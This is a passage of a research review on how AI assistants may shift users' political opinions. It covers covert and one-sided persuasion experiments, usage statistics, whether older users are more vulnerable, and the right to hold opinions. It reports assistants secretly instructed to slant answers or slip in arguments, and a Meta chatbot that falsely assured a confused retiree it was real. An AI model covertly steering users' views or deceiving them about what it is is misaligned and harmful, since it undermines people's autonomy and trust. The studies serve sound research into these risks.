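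The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the assistant the most chances to persuade them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's opinions did not shift more than the bottom third's.

The models could persuade people. In a separate experiment with 1,000 participants, a single open conversation about basic income shifted participants' opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

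A side test suggests that secrecy was not the main problem either. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues secretly instructed the assistant to tell some users that social media is good for mental health, without volunteering any harms, and to steer web searches towards favourable evidence. For other users, the instructions were to give a balanced account. They then paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. The one-sided version shifted people's opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income.

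Three weeks later, the difference was 0.10 standard deviations, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, which could be due to chance. The effect on one belief about the evidence lasted somewhat longer than the overall shift. Eight weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, people who had used the one-sided assistant were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

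The two tests are not perfectly comparable, because people may hold firmer views on one subject than on the other, and in the social media test even the comparison group heard some arguments in favour. But the social media test is closer to what happens when a user raises a subject and the assistant gives a slanted answer, without having to bring the subject up itself.

### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 for each). These differences are small, and most people in the group probably noticed nothing. The persuasion was much more obvious in the open conversation, where the differences were 1.55 standard deviations for trying to persuade and 1.28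 for bias.

Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion carries a commercial cost, because a company that argued harder or raised politics more often would be easier to catch and would lose customers. Their evidence is suggestive. The covert group said they were less willing to continue using the assistant, but they trusted it about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. They were also paid to use it, which could have hidden a drop in use. But the consent form had told them they might encounter persuasive information, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users.

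### How a large effect shrinks across a population

Suppose one million people vote in a referendum, and some of them first have a conversation that raises that group's support for the proposal by 21 percentage points.

| Share of voters who have the conversation | Number of voters | Extra yes votes | Rise in the yes vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 2,100 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 10,500 | 1.05 |
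| 100% | 1,000,000 | 210,000 | 21 |

Each extra yes vote here replaces a no vote, so the gap between the two sides changes by twice as much as the yes share. If 1% of voters have the conversation, the gap changes by 0.42 points, which would decide only a very close referendum. If 5% do, it changes by 2.1 points, which could decide quite a few.

These figures are probably too high for a real campaign. The assistant in the experiment always argued against the user's view, so nearly everyone had room to move toward its position. A company that wanted a yes vote would also reach many people who already planned to vote yes. The effect would also fade. If 40% of it remained after a month, roughly as in the British experiment, reaching 5% of voters a month before the referendum would raise the yes vote by about 0.4 points.

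Persuasion also depends on who has these conversations. Velez and colleagues expect people who bring up politics with an assistant to be unusually interested in it, and the opinions of such people tend to be harder to change. But someone who asks about an obscure ballot measure may have no opinion yet, and could be swayed more than the average participant in an experiment.

### How often people ask about politics

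The best public data on political use comes from conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 US conversations from one week in late September.

| Kind of conversation | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|
| Touches on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Asks whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% |
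| Breaks Anthropic's rules on elections | About 0.002% |

EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) adds that the sample was random and that 0.01% was the upper end of the confidence interval for voting recommendations. That would be about 25 conversations in the whole sample. The share is tiny, but many people use assistants, and at that rate 100 million conversations would include 10,000 requests for advice on how to vote.

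The records from the basic income experiment are similar, although they come from a different assistant and a keyword search. The midterm elections came up in about 0.7% of conversations, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, while everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5%. A company that waited for users to mention abortion would therefore rarely get the chance to change their opinions on it.

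Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analyses data that Anthropic released on conversations in April and May 2026. Politics was the main subject of about half a percent of them, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary. Only 3% produced advice or a recommendation.

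Elections raise these shares. Eight states with enough data held primaries in May, and Free Systems compared them with 22 states that voted later. The primaries increased the share of conversations that were about politics by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. With only eight states, this increase could easily be due to chance, but of the 210 topics that Free Systems checked, only two rose more than politics in the states with May primaries.

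According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics on Election Day, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in late September. An average from a quiet week can therefore badly understate exposure on the days when it matters most, although many people will already have voted or made up their minds by Election Day.

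Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But people asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want Claude's help weighing the options or deciding. These contests get little news coverage, so voters have few other sources to check the answer against, and an assistant may have few good sources to draw on.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT. It said that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. On immigration, it listed several positions for the sitting senator but found less about the challenger, and said it had avoided filling the gap with generic Democratic positions. That was careful, but the voter still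 learned more about the senator than about the challenger.

In a case reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a Los Angeles voter wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the final round of the mayoral election and was unsure which of two other candidates to support. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman. The voter had set the goal, so the advice was tactical and not an attempt to change anyone's politics, but Claude still recommended a particular candidate based on its own judgement of the race.

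The low numbers for advice are only partly reassuring, because requests for information also give an assistant a chance to influence opinions. Facts seem to be what persuades people in open argument, and a slanted summary can shift opinions even if it contains no recommendation. A reader commented on Free Systems that people presumably ask about subjects they are still unsure about, so the answers may affect them more than information they did not seek.

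### Why a share of conversations is not a share of people

Another reader of Free Systems objected that the share of conversations is a poor guide to how many people use AI for politics, because one person may start many conversations on the same topic. Suppose 100 people each have 20 conversations in a week, and 0.5% of the 2,000 conversations are about an election. Those ten conversations could come from one person or from ten, so between 1% and 10% of users might have discussed the election.

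The share of people who have had at least one conversation about the election also grows over time, even if the share of conversations about it stays the same. Someone who has ten conversations a week will have 80 in eight weeks. If each had a 0.5% chance of being about the election, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.995⁸⁰, or about 33%.

In practice, political conversations are not spread so evenly. In the basic income experiment, which recorded both measures, the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and people in that group had about 65 conversations each. If the mentions had fallen at random, about 90% of the group would have seen at least one. Only 60% did, because some people gave the assistant many opportunities to raise the subject and others gave it few or none. Even so, these infrequent mentions reached more than half of the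 group.

Surveys count people directly but seldom ask about politics. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by NPR, about half of American adults said they use chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they do so to search for information. That is roughly a fifth of all adults, some of whom must come across political subjects. A record of how many users had at least one political conversation in the month before an election would be much more useful than either kind of figure.

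### Trust and personalisation over time

If familiarity makes people trust an assistant more, each conversation could become more persuasive. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied part of this process in *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's AI had no memory of earlier sessions, another's received summaries of them, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

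In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI as the days went on and rated it more competent and more useful. Personalisation made no measurable difference to any of these ratings, so repeated use seems to have mattered more. But everyone in the study talked to an AI, so some of the rise may come from people getting used to the task. The analysis also covers only people who completed all five days.

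Personalisation had mixed effects on people's willingness to take advice. After the first session, both personalised groups reported less willingness to follow the AI's advice than the group without personalisation. The researchers suggest that an AI that already seems to know someone can feel intrusive. This cannot fully explain the result, because the AI with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on that day. Its instructions on how to personalise may have changed its answers. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and fastest among people whose AI had a profile.

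At the end, the researchers asked people to judge the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. People whose AI had a memory accepted, on average, about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than people whose AI had none, but they did not accept more impossible ones. This is weak evidence that memory makes people more receptive to an assistant without making them uncritical.

People also revealed more about themselves with each session, and the increase was steepest with the AI that had a memory. A company could use such details to choose arguments, though so far personalised arguments have been only slightly more persuasive than general ones. After five days, people in two of the three groups felt less comfortable than before asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. This may matter more for opinions in the long run, because if it also happened with political questions,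 people would hear fewer views that could correct a slanted answer.

None of these conversations was about politics, and five days is a short time. In the basic income experiment, the covert arguments had a larger effect on people who trusted the assistant beforehand (0.060 standard deviations) than on those who did not (0.021), but this difference could easily be due to chance. There is reasonable evidence that people warm to an assistant as they use it, but much weaker evidence that this makes their political opinions easier to change. The most worrying combination seems to be an assistant that remembers a user's opinions and also tends to agree with them, which Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues leave to future research.

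### Two readings of the field experiment

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because persuasive conversations are rare in ordinary use and assistants cannot force users into them. Their conclusion is stronger because their own experiment used a policy on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to keep talking to the assistant, and included features that steered users towards economics. They expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

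The experiment may instead understate what a determined company could do. The assistant could raise basic income only briefly and at most once in a conversation. The researchers changed its instructions, but they did not post-train it to persuade or change its sources on basic income to favor one side. People had used the assistant for only four weeks before the covert arguments began, and the arguments lasted eight weeks, while a real company could continue for years. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the effect was so small, so it is unclear how long it lasted.

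Of these limits, the assistant's restraint probably matters more than its lack of persuasion training or the length of the study. An assistant that argued at length whenever it could would probably have a larger effect, but more users would notice. In the British experiment, post-training for persuasion made open models about a third more persuasive. An equal gain would raise the covert effect only from 0.034 to about 0.045 standard deviations. More time might not help much either, since the effect did not grow across the weekly surveys and people with more exposure did not change their opinions more.

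The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence that a company would gain little by slipping brief remarks about one policy into unrelated conversations. It is much weaker evidence about slanted answers to users' own questions. The social media test is more relevant to those answers, and it found a larger effect that took weeks to fade. The people most exposed to this influence may be those who ask for help with a judicial race or ballot measure shortly before they vote.

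A company could also give its assistant a general political lean instead of promoting one policy. By Anthropic's figures, such a lean could affect the 5.75% of conversations that touch on politics or social issues, compared with the 0.04% about abortion in the basic income experiment. Velez and colleagues argue that a general lean would be easier to detect because it would change answers on many subjects. They did not test whether many small shifts in the same direction would add up to a change in someone's politics.

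## Are older users more vulnerable?

Calling older users vulnerable can mean four things. They may change their minds more readily than younger people when an assistant argues with them, have more of the conversations in which it can influence them, be less likely to notice that an answer favours one side, or lose more if it misleads them. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a retired man who asks an assistant about a cut to the state pension might be no easier to persuade than his grandson, but still have far more to lose from a wrong answer.

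### How easily older people change their minds

The most direct evidence comes from a Japanese study, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), which compared 56 students aged 19 to 28 with 74 people aged 65 to 83. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem, a moral puzzle in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch sends the trolley down a track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge to his death. Participants rated how appropriate the sacrifice was, from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate).

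An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view. The researchers had recorded four arguments, one for each side of each dilemma. All four gave reasons and avoided emotional appeals. Participants read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again. The researchers counted anyone whose rating crossed the middle of the scale as having reversed their judgement.

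| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their judgement, switch dilemma | 23% | 39% |
| Reversed their judgement, footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% |
| Had used a large language model before | 84% | 12% |

Older people reversed more often in both dilemmas, but the overall effect of age was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). If age made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 8% of such studies, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The study was also rather small for detecting an age effect. The researchers estimate that it could do so reliably only if one group's odds of reversing (the number who reversed divided by the number who did not) were about 3.45 times the other's. Older people's odds were about 2.1 times those of younger people in the switch dilemma and 1.4 times in the footbridge dilemma. The result is therefore compatible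 with both no age difference and a fairly large one.

The difference was clearer in how far people's ratings moved. Older people's ratings changed significantly more overall (p = 0.03), entirely because of the switch dilemma; in the footbridge dilemma, the two groups' ratings moved about equally far. This measure includes people who went from 6 to 4, whom the count of reversals leaves out. But it ignores direction, so it would also include anyone who moved away from the argument.

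Tamura and colleagues also gave everyone a standard intelligence test with ten parts. Older people who reversed their judgement in the footbridge dilemma scored lower on nine of the ten parts than older people who did not. This pattern did not appear in the switch dilemma, or among the students in either dilemma. Since the link appeared in only one of four comparisons, and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, it needs confirming in another study.

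Tamura and colleagues favor cognitive offloading as the explanation, which means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to save mental effort. Memory and speed of thought usually decline with age, so an older person may be more willing to accept a finished argument than to work out a reply. However, a wish to save effort could also lead someone to ignore the argument and keep their first answer. The researchers considered both predictions before settling on offloading, but they did not measure how hard anyone was thinking.

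Another possible explanation is the content of the arguments. Most people initially approved of pulling the switch, so most then read an argument against it, which often appealed to moral rules against sacrificing someone. Earlier research suggests that older people give such rules more weight. If so, they may have changed their opinions more because they read a reason they cared about, which would not be a weakness.

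Trust in AI does not seem to explain the results. The two groups trusted it about equally, and neither trust nor experience with language models predicted who reversed their decision. People were more likely to reverse if they found the decision difficult and, in the switch dilemma, if they felt unsure of their first answer. Older people started out more confident than the students, which should have made them less likely to reverse.

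The experiment provides little evidence about AI in particular, because nobody heard the same arguments from a person. No one answered twice without reading an argument, either, so some of the changes may reflect second thoughts or the awkwardness of having an experimenter present an objection. Only 9 of the 74 older people had used a language model before, which makes it hard to separate the effects of age from those of novelty. Trolley problems are also very different from political questions, on which a 74-year-old has had decades to form opinions.

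Other features of the study could have caused it to underestimate the effect. The older group scored well above average for their age on the intelligence test, and people with lower scores might have changed their minds more. Participants also watched a recording and could not reply, and conversation is usually more persuasive than a fixed message.

### What larger persuasion studies show about age

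*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people debated with either a person or an AI. Age had no significant effect on whether participants moved towards their opponent's view, and neither did gender, ethnicity, education or employment. Only political affiliation seemed to matter, as Republicans had 60% higher odds of doing so. The analysis covered human and AI opponents together, so it is evidence that older people were not much easier to persuade in general, but it does not test whether an AI has a particular advantage over a human in persuading them.

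The large British experiment provides only indirect evidence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recorded participants' ages, but their supplement does not compare age groups. They reweighted their main results to match the British population by age, sex and education, and found nearly the same effects. If older people were far more persuadable and underrepresented in the sample, reweighting should have increased the measured effects.

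This check could easily miss a moderate difference. Suppose people over 65 made up 5% of a sample but 20% of the population, and a conversation shifted their opinions by 15 points and everyone else's by 9. Reweighting would raise the average shift only from 9.3 points to 10.2, even though the older group's opinions shifted two-thirds more.

The small benefit of personalisation in the same experiment does not rule out an age difference, even though age was among the facts that some of the models received. If every argument moved older people twice as far as younger people, the same arguments would still work best for everyone, so knowing a user's age would not help the model choose between them. Earlier research that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite is more relevant, because it found that new information shifts people's political attitudes by similar amounts largely regardless of their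 demographic group. Those experiments did not use conversations with AI, however.

On present evidence, a large age difference in political persuasion looks unlikely, and a modest one is quite possible.

### How often older people meet the influence

Older people use assistants much less than younger people do. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults.

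| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Get news from them | Read AI summaries in search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 15% | 72% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 17% | 68% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 13% | 59% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 8% | 38% |

This gap could outweigh a difference in persuadability. Suppose a persuasive conversation moves older people 50% further than younger people, but older people are only a third as likely to have one. The average effect across all older people would then be half the average effect across all younger people (1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5). Brief covert arguments would probably reach even fewer older people, because in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant never mentioned basic income to 40% of the covert group.

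Among people who use chatbots, about 35% of those over 65 get news from them, compared with about 23% of those under 30. For medical advice, the figures are about 48% and 41%. These figures come from dividing the share of each age group that uses chatbots for each purpose by the share that uses them at all, and they are approximate because the original percentages were rounded. They suggest that although few older people use chatbots, those who do are at least as likely as younger users to ask about things that matter to them, such as news and health.

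Exposure is also rising. In 2024, only 12% of Americans over 65 had used a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center, which asked a slightly different question. The health website Think Global Health says that nearly 8 in 10 older Americans have used AI, but that includes AI of any kind.

For now, search engines may be a more important route than chatbots for manipulating older users' opinions. More people over 65 read AI summaries in search results than use chatbots, and another 14% of this age group are not sure whether they read them. A summary can be slanted without any conversation, and people who do not realise that an AI wrote it have no particular reason to be wary.

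### Whether older people notice it less

Older people know less about chatbots than younger people and are less confident using them. In Pew's survey, 20% of people over 65 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 66% of people under 30. In the older group, 6% were very or extremely confident about using them, compared with 31% of the younger group. *Navigating the World of AI*, by AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that 8% of people over 50 feel they know AI well enough to explain it in detail.

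None of these figures measures whether people can recognise a slanted answer. Low confidence could help if it makes someone check an answer with a doctor or in a newspaper. Older Americans are also roughly evenly split over whether to trust AI-generated content, so it would be wrong to call them gullible as a group.

Natalie Ebner, who studies elder fraud at the University of Florida, told Think Global Health that older adults have a stronger "truth bias" than younger ones, meaning they are more likely to assume that what they hear is honest. That could make them slower to suspect an assistant with secret instructions.

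But people are very bad at noticing this kind of influence, as the experiments with elite debaters and biased autocomplete showed. If nearly everyone misses it, older people cannot do much worse. No study seems to directly compare age groups on whether they notice a slant in an assistant's answers.

### Whether older people lose more

The stakes are probably higher for older people when they ask about health or money. AARP found that 41% of AI users over 50 had asked an AI tool a health question and 62% expected to do so in the next year. A false belief about how two drugs interact is more dangerous to someone who takes six medicines than to someone who takes none. A retired person also has less time to earn back money lost through a bad decision.

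It is less clear why manipulation would harm older people more when the opinion concerns politics, morals or religion, since a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old have the same interest in making up their own minds. Isolation may make a difference, because someone who talks to few people has fewer chances to hear what was wrong with an answer. Think Global Health reports that about a third of older Americans are lonely and a quarter are socially isolated. Many younger people are lonely too.

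### Fraud and companionship

Reports of AI harming older people are mostly about scams and companion chatbots. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. They sent 268 emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked. One was an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently nearly lost money in a real scam.

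The trial included no younger people, so it cannot show whether age made a difference. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. Clicking a link also requires very little change of opinion. One email offered free coffee, and someone who fell for it was mistaken about the sender but presumably kept the same opinions about everything else.

Heiding and Lermen also cite FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. The about 147,000 victims lost an average of roughly $33,000 each. These losses depend on how easily older people are deceived, but also on how often criminals target them and how much they have saved.

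*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey. He had had a stroke some years earlier and had recently become confused and got lost in his own neighbourhood. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with him on Facebook Messenger, assured him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. The chat carried the label "AI" in small letters and began with a warning that AI had generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed the warning off the screen.

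The case is good evidence that a label may not protect someone who is confused, but much weaker evidence about older people's opinions. Wongbandue was ill as well as old, and the belief that led to his death was that a particular woman existed and was waiting for him. His wife and daughter could not talk him out of the trip, but that does not show how he would have responded to a chatbot arguing about taxes.

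People can also become strongly attached to a bot's companionship even if it does not change what they believe. One victim of a romance scam told Think Global Health that they knew the bot did not really love them. They valued it anyway because it texted them when they woke up, while their children did not call even once a month.

### Age or circumstances

Some researchers object to treating age as a weakness. *Leveraging Chatbots to Combat Health Misinformation for Older Adults* (Peng, Lee and Lim, 2024) describes a "deficit model" of ageing, in which growing old is a loss and older people need help. Critics call this model ageist. They point out that older people do not usually see themselves that way, and that many refuse to use technology designed on that assumption.

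The objection is especially strong for opinions. It is insulting to call a 74-year-old susceptible for changing her mind after hearing a good argument if a 30-year-old who does the same is open-minded. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their participants gave in to undue pressure or sensibly reconsidered, since the dilemmas have no correct answer. Age is also a crude guide to any individual. Intelligence scores varied nearly twice as much in the study's older group as among the students, although students are an unusually uniform group.

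A common reply is that vulnerability depends on circumstances. People may be easier to influence when they are grieving, ill, lonely, new to a technology or unsure about a subject, and most of these can happen at any age. The Japanese results fit this view fairly well, because in both dilemmas people who found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it. Wongbandue's history also fits, since before his stroke he had paid for an engineering degree by washing dishes and then worked his way up through New York's restaurant kitchens.

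This view also places less of the responsibility on users. Clara Berridge, who studies elder care and technology at the University of Washington, told Think Global Health that it is "just foolhardy" to distribute a technology that is both useful and harmful and expect older people to understand and manage all the risks themselves. She considers it a shared responsibility to make sure that people of all ages have company and feel they belong.

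Age is still somewhat useful as a warning sign, because dementia and bereavement become more common in later life. Some laws ban companies from exploiting weaknesses that come with age. Protection based on age would reach many people who have dementia or are bereaved, but it would also cover millions who do not need it and miss a lonely 25-year-old who talks to a chatbot all night. Based on the evidence about opinions, it seems more sensible to protect people according to their situation where possible, and everyone otherwise.

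### How assistants can help older users

Cognitive offloading can be a benefit as well as a risk. Tamura and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which using a language model to look for information made decisions feel less difficult for older people. Someone who finds it tiring to compare three parties' plans for social care may reach a better-informed opinion with an assistant's help if its summary is fair. But if the summary is slanted, the same person has less energy to check it.

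Think Global Health reports that frail and depressed older people increasingly use chatbots for support with care and to feel less lonely. Wongbandue's widow told Horwitz that she objected to the flirting but would not mind an AI that helped someone her age out of depression. However, one researcher at MIT found that the most isolated users spent the longest talking to a chatbot and became lonelier over time.

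Peng and colleagues asked 17 people aged 50 and over to design chatbots that would help them deal with false health information. The participants wanted to learn how to judge information and reach their own conclusions rather than simply be told what was true. They also wanted help with disagreements with friends and relatives, because false claims caused them more trouble in those relationships than in deciding what to believe. Many distrusted technology companies and doubted that governments could regulate them.

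The researchers mostly picked people who were good at spotting false claims, and they held the workshops in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Less confident people might have preferred a direct answer. But the chatbot these participants described would save older users the effort of finding evidence while leaving them to judge it themselves.

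## What the right to hold opinions protects

The people who helped Peng and colleagues design health chatbots wanted to judge information for themselves. International law gives everyone a right to do so, and no public interest can justify violating it. But courts have rarely applied the right, so few decisions show what a violation looks like. Aswad (2020), in *Losing the Freedom to Be Human*, suggests that lawyers neglected it because they assumed nobody could interfere with another person's thoughts.

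### The wording

The right first appeared in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Article 19 gives everyone "the right to freedom of opinion and expression", which includes "freedom to hold opinions without interference" and freedom to seek, receive and share information and ideas in any medium and across borders. The Declaration is not a treaty. It also allows states to limit all the rights in it by law, for example to protect public order or other people's rights, so it gives holding an opinion no more protection than expressing one.

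The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty, separates the right to hold opinions from freedom of expression. Article 19(1) reads: "Everyone shall have the right to hold opinions without interference." Article 19(2) protects freedom of expression, which Article 19(3) allows states to restrict if the restriction is set out in law and necessary for one of a few listed purposes, such as national security, public health or the reputations of others. Article 19(3) applies only to expression, so Article 19 does not allow states to restrict the right to hold opinions. For example, a government at war may be entitled to fine a newspaper for printing troop positions, but it may never fine a reader for thinking that the war is wrong.

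Aswad points out that the Covenant's article on privacy forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference. Article 19(1) forbids interference with opinions without that qualification. This supports a broad reading of the right, but it doesn't settle what counts as interference with an opinion.

### What the drafters argued about

The words "to hold" and "without interference" come largely from Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor who represented the United States on a UN sub-commission in early 1948. Congressional committees were then requiring Americans to state their views on communism or be punished for contempt, so Chafee wanted the Declaration to protect people who kept their opinions to themselves as well as people who expressed them. When a drafting group dropped "to hold" from the text, he persuaded the sub-commission to put it back. Because his example concerned forced disclosure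 and punishment, it is of little help in deciding how the right applies to persuasion.

During the 1950 negotiations on the Covenant, Belgium and Chile thought a right to hold opinions was unnecessary because nobody could control opinions. The British delegate replied that totalitarian governments did control them, by restricting people's sources of information, and that interference could begin before a person had formed an opinion. France added that people are persecuted for opinions that others only assume they hold. China then proposed giving freedom of opinion its own paragraph, without the limits that apply to expression, and the delegates agreed by nine votes to two, with four abstentions.

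The British remarks are the best historical evidence that the right covers how people form opinions as well as the opinions they already have. But the remarks are brief and concerned governments that censored the news.

Delegates also disagreed about whether Article 19 should cover interference by private parties. The United States and the United Kingdom wanted to limit it to interference by governments, while France and Lebanon did not. The American wording lost by eight votes to five. Aswad concludes that the majority wanted governments to regulate private interference. However, the French argument on record was about freedom of information, not opinion, so it is safer to conclude that the drafters refused to rule out protection against private parties.

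### How the Human Rights Committee reads the right

The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, monitors how states apply the Covenant. It publishes "general comments", which interpret the treaty and carry considerable authority but do not bind states. Its *General comment No. 34* (2011) is the main one on Article 19. Only two of its 52 paragraphs, 9 and 10, deal specifically with what freedom of opinion covers.

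In paragraph 9, the Committee says the Covenant allows no exception to the right to hold opinions. The right covers political, scientific, historic, moral and religious opinions, and people may change their opinions whenever and for whatever reason they freely choose. States may not make it a crime to hold an opinion, or harass, intimidate, stigmatise or arrest people for opinions they may hold. In paragraph 10, the Committee prohibits "any form of effort to coerce" people into holding or not holding an opinion, and adds that freedom to express an opinion includes freedom not to express it.

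Neither paragraph mentions manipulation. Aswad argues that the Committee's ban on coercion covers it, because "any form of effort" is broad and one dictionary meaning of "coerce" is to control someone by exploiting fear or anxiety. This is a weak basis for such an important extension. A guilt trip might fit that definition, but a secretly slanted summary exploits neither fear nor anxiety. Many philosophers also distinguish coercion from manipulation, and the Committee could easily have named both.

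According to the Committee, Article 19 of the Covenant binds states, not companies, but states must protect people from private parties who would impair their freedom of opinion. This duty applies only to the extent that the right is "amenable to application between private persons or entities", and the Committee does not define that extent.

### Freedom of opinion and freedom of thought

Article 18 of the Covenant protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Delegates argued for years about whether freedom of thought differed from freedom of opinion and never settled the matter. India called the difference "fundamental", but the official record does not show what India thought it was. The United Kingdom said at one point that freedom of thought concerned only religious opinion.

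The Committee has since interpreted both rights so broadly that they largely overlap. It said in a 1993 comment that freedom of thought covers all matters, and in a 2011 comment that freedom of opinion covers religious opinions. A person's view on whether God exists, or on whether income tax is fair, could therefore come under either article.

The two rights differ more in the European Convention on Human Rights, which places freedom of opinion inside its article on freedom of expression.

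| Provision | What it protects | Can a state restrict what people think? | Can a state suspend the right in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant, Article 18 | Thought, conscience and religion | No, only how they act on a religion or belief | No |
| Covenant, Article 19(1) | Opinions on any subject | No | Article 4 does not rule it out, but the Committee does |
| European Convention, Article 9 | Thought, conscience and religion | No, only how they act on a religion or belief | The wording allows it |
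| European Convention, Article 10 | Opinions, as part of freedom of expression | The wording allows it | The wording allows it |

Article 10 also protects opinions only from interference "by public authority". *Right to Freedom of Expression*, a chapter in an online textbook, shows that Article 11 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights uses the same phrase. In Europe, then, anyone who wants absolute protection for their political opinions has to rely mainly on Article 9. But Rinaldi (2026), in *Political Manipulation in the Age of Interactive AI*, observes that in practice Article 9 has protected only settled religious and philosophical beliefs. A voter who is still making up their mind about a tax has no such belief for Article 9 to protect.

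### A prison that rewarded conversion

The clearest decision on pressure to change an opinion is the UN Human Rights Committee's *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003). Kang opposed South Korea's military government in the 1980s and received a life sentence for espionage, after a confession that he said interrogators had obtained by torture. The Committee could not examine the trial because it took place before 1990, when South Korea accepted the Committee's power to hear individual complaints.

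It could examine what happened in prison afterwards. The authorities classed Kang as a communist, which he denied, and placed him under an "ideology conversion system". Prisoners who renounced their political opinions got better treatment and a better chance of parole. Kang refused and spent 13 years in solitary confinement.

The Committee found that the system was coercive and discriminated between prisoners because of their political opinions. The system therefore violated Articles 18(1) and 19(1), each together with Article 26, which guarantees equality before the law. The Committee reached the same view of the system's later replacement, an oath to obey the law. It also held that the solitary confinement violated the article on the humane treatment of prisoners.

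The decision shows that offering someone benefits can amount to coercion, at least when the person making the offer controls the other's daily life and release. The pressure does not have to work, since the Committee found a violation even though Kang never converted.

But the Committee's reasoning does not fit an absolute right well. It noted that South Korea had failed to show that the system was necessary for any of the purposes that justify restrictions under Articles 18 and 19. No such purpose can justify restricting the right in Article 19(1), so South Korea should not have had the chance to offer one. The Committee also described the system as restricting freedom of expression, although the system was meant to change what prisoners thought. Even so, the Committee's 2011 comment cites Kang's case as authority for the ban on coercing opinions.

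### A conversation on a doorstep in Crete

*Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerns much milder pressure. Minos Kokkinakis, a retired businessman and Jehovah's Witness, had been arrested more than 60 times for proselytism, or trying to convert others. In March 1986 he and his wife called on Georgia Kyriakaki, the wife of the cantor at a local Orthodox church. They talked to her about religion and pacifism for 10 or 15 minutes, until her husband called the police.

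A Greek law of the 1930s made it a crime to try to undermine someone's religious beliefs by fraud, by inducements, or by taking advantage of their "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". An appeal court found that Kokkinakis had analysed the Bible so skilfully that Kyriakaki could not challenge him, and sentenced him to three months in prison, which it converted into a fine. Kyriakaki testified that the conversation had not influenced her beliefs.

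The European Court held by six votes to three that Greece had violated Kokkinakis's freedom of religion under Article 9. The Court said that this freedom includes the right to try to convince a neighbour, because otherwise the freedom to change one's religion would probably remain a "dead letter".

The Court contrasted this with improper proselytism. Drawing on a 1956 report for the World Council of Churches, it listed examples such as offering material or social advantages to win new members, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, and using violence or brainwashing. States may punish such conduct. But the Court declined to define improper proselytism in general, and it ruled against Greece because the Greek courts had only repeated the wording of the law without explaining what was improper about Kokkinakis's conduct.

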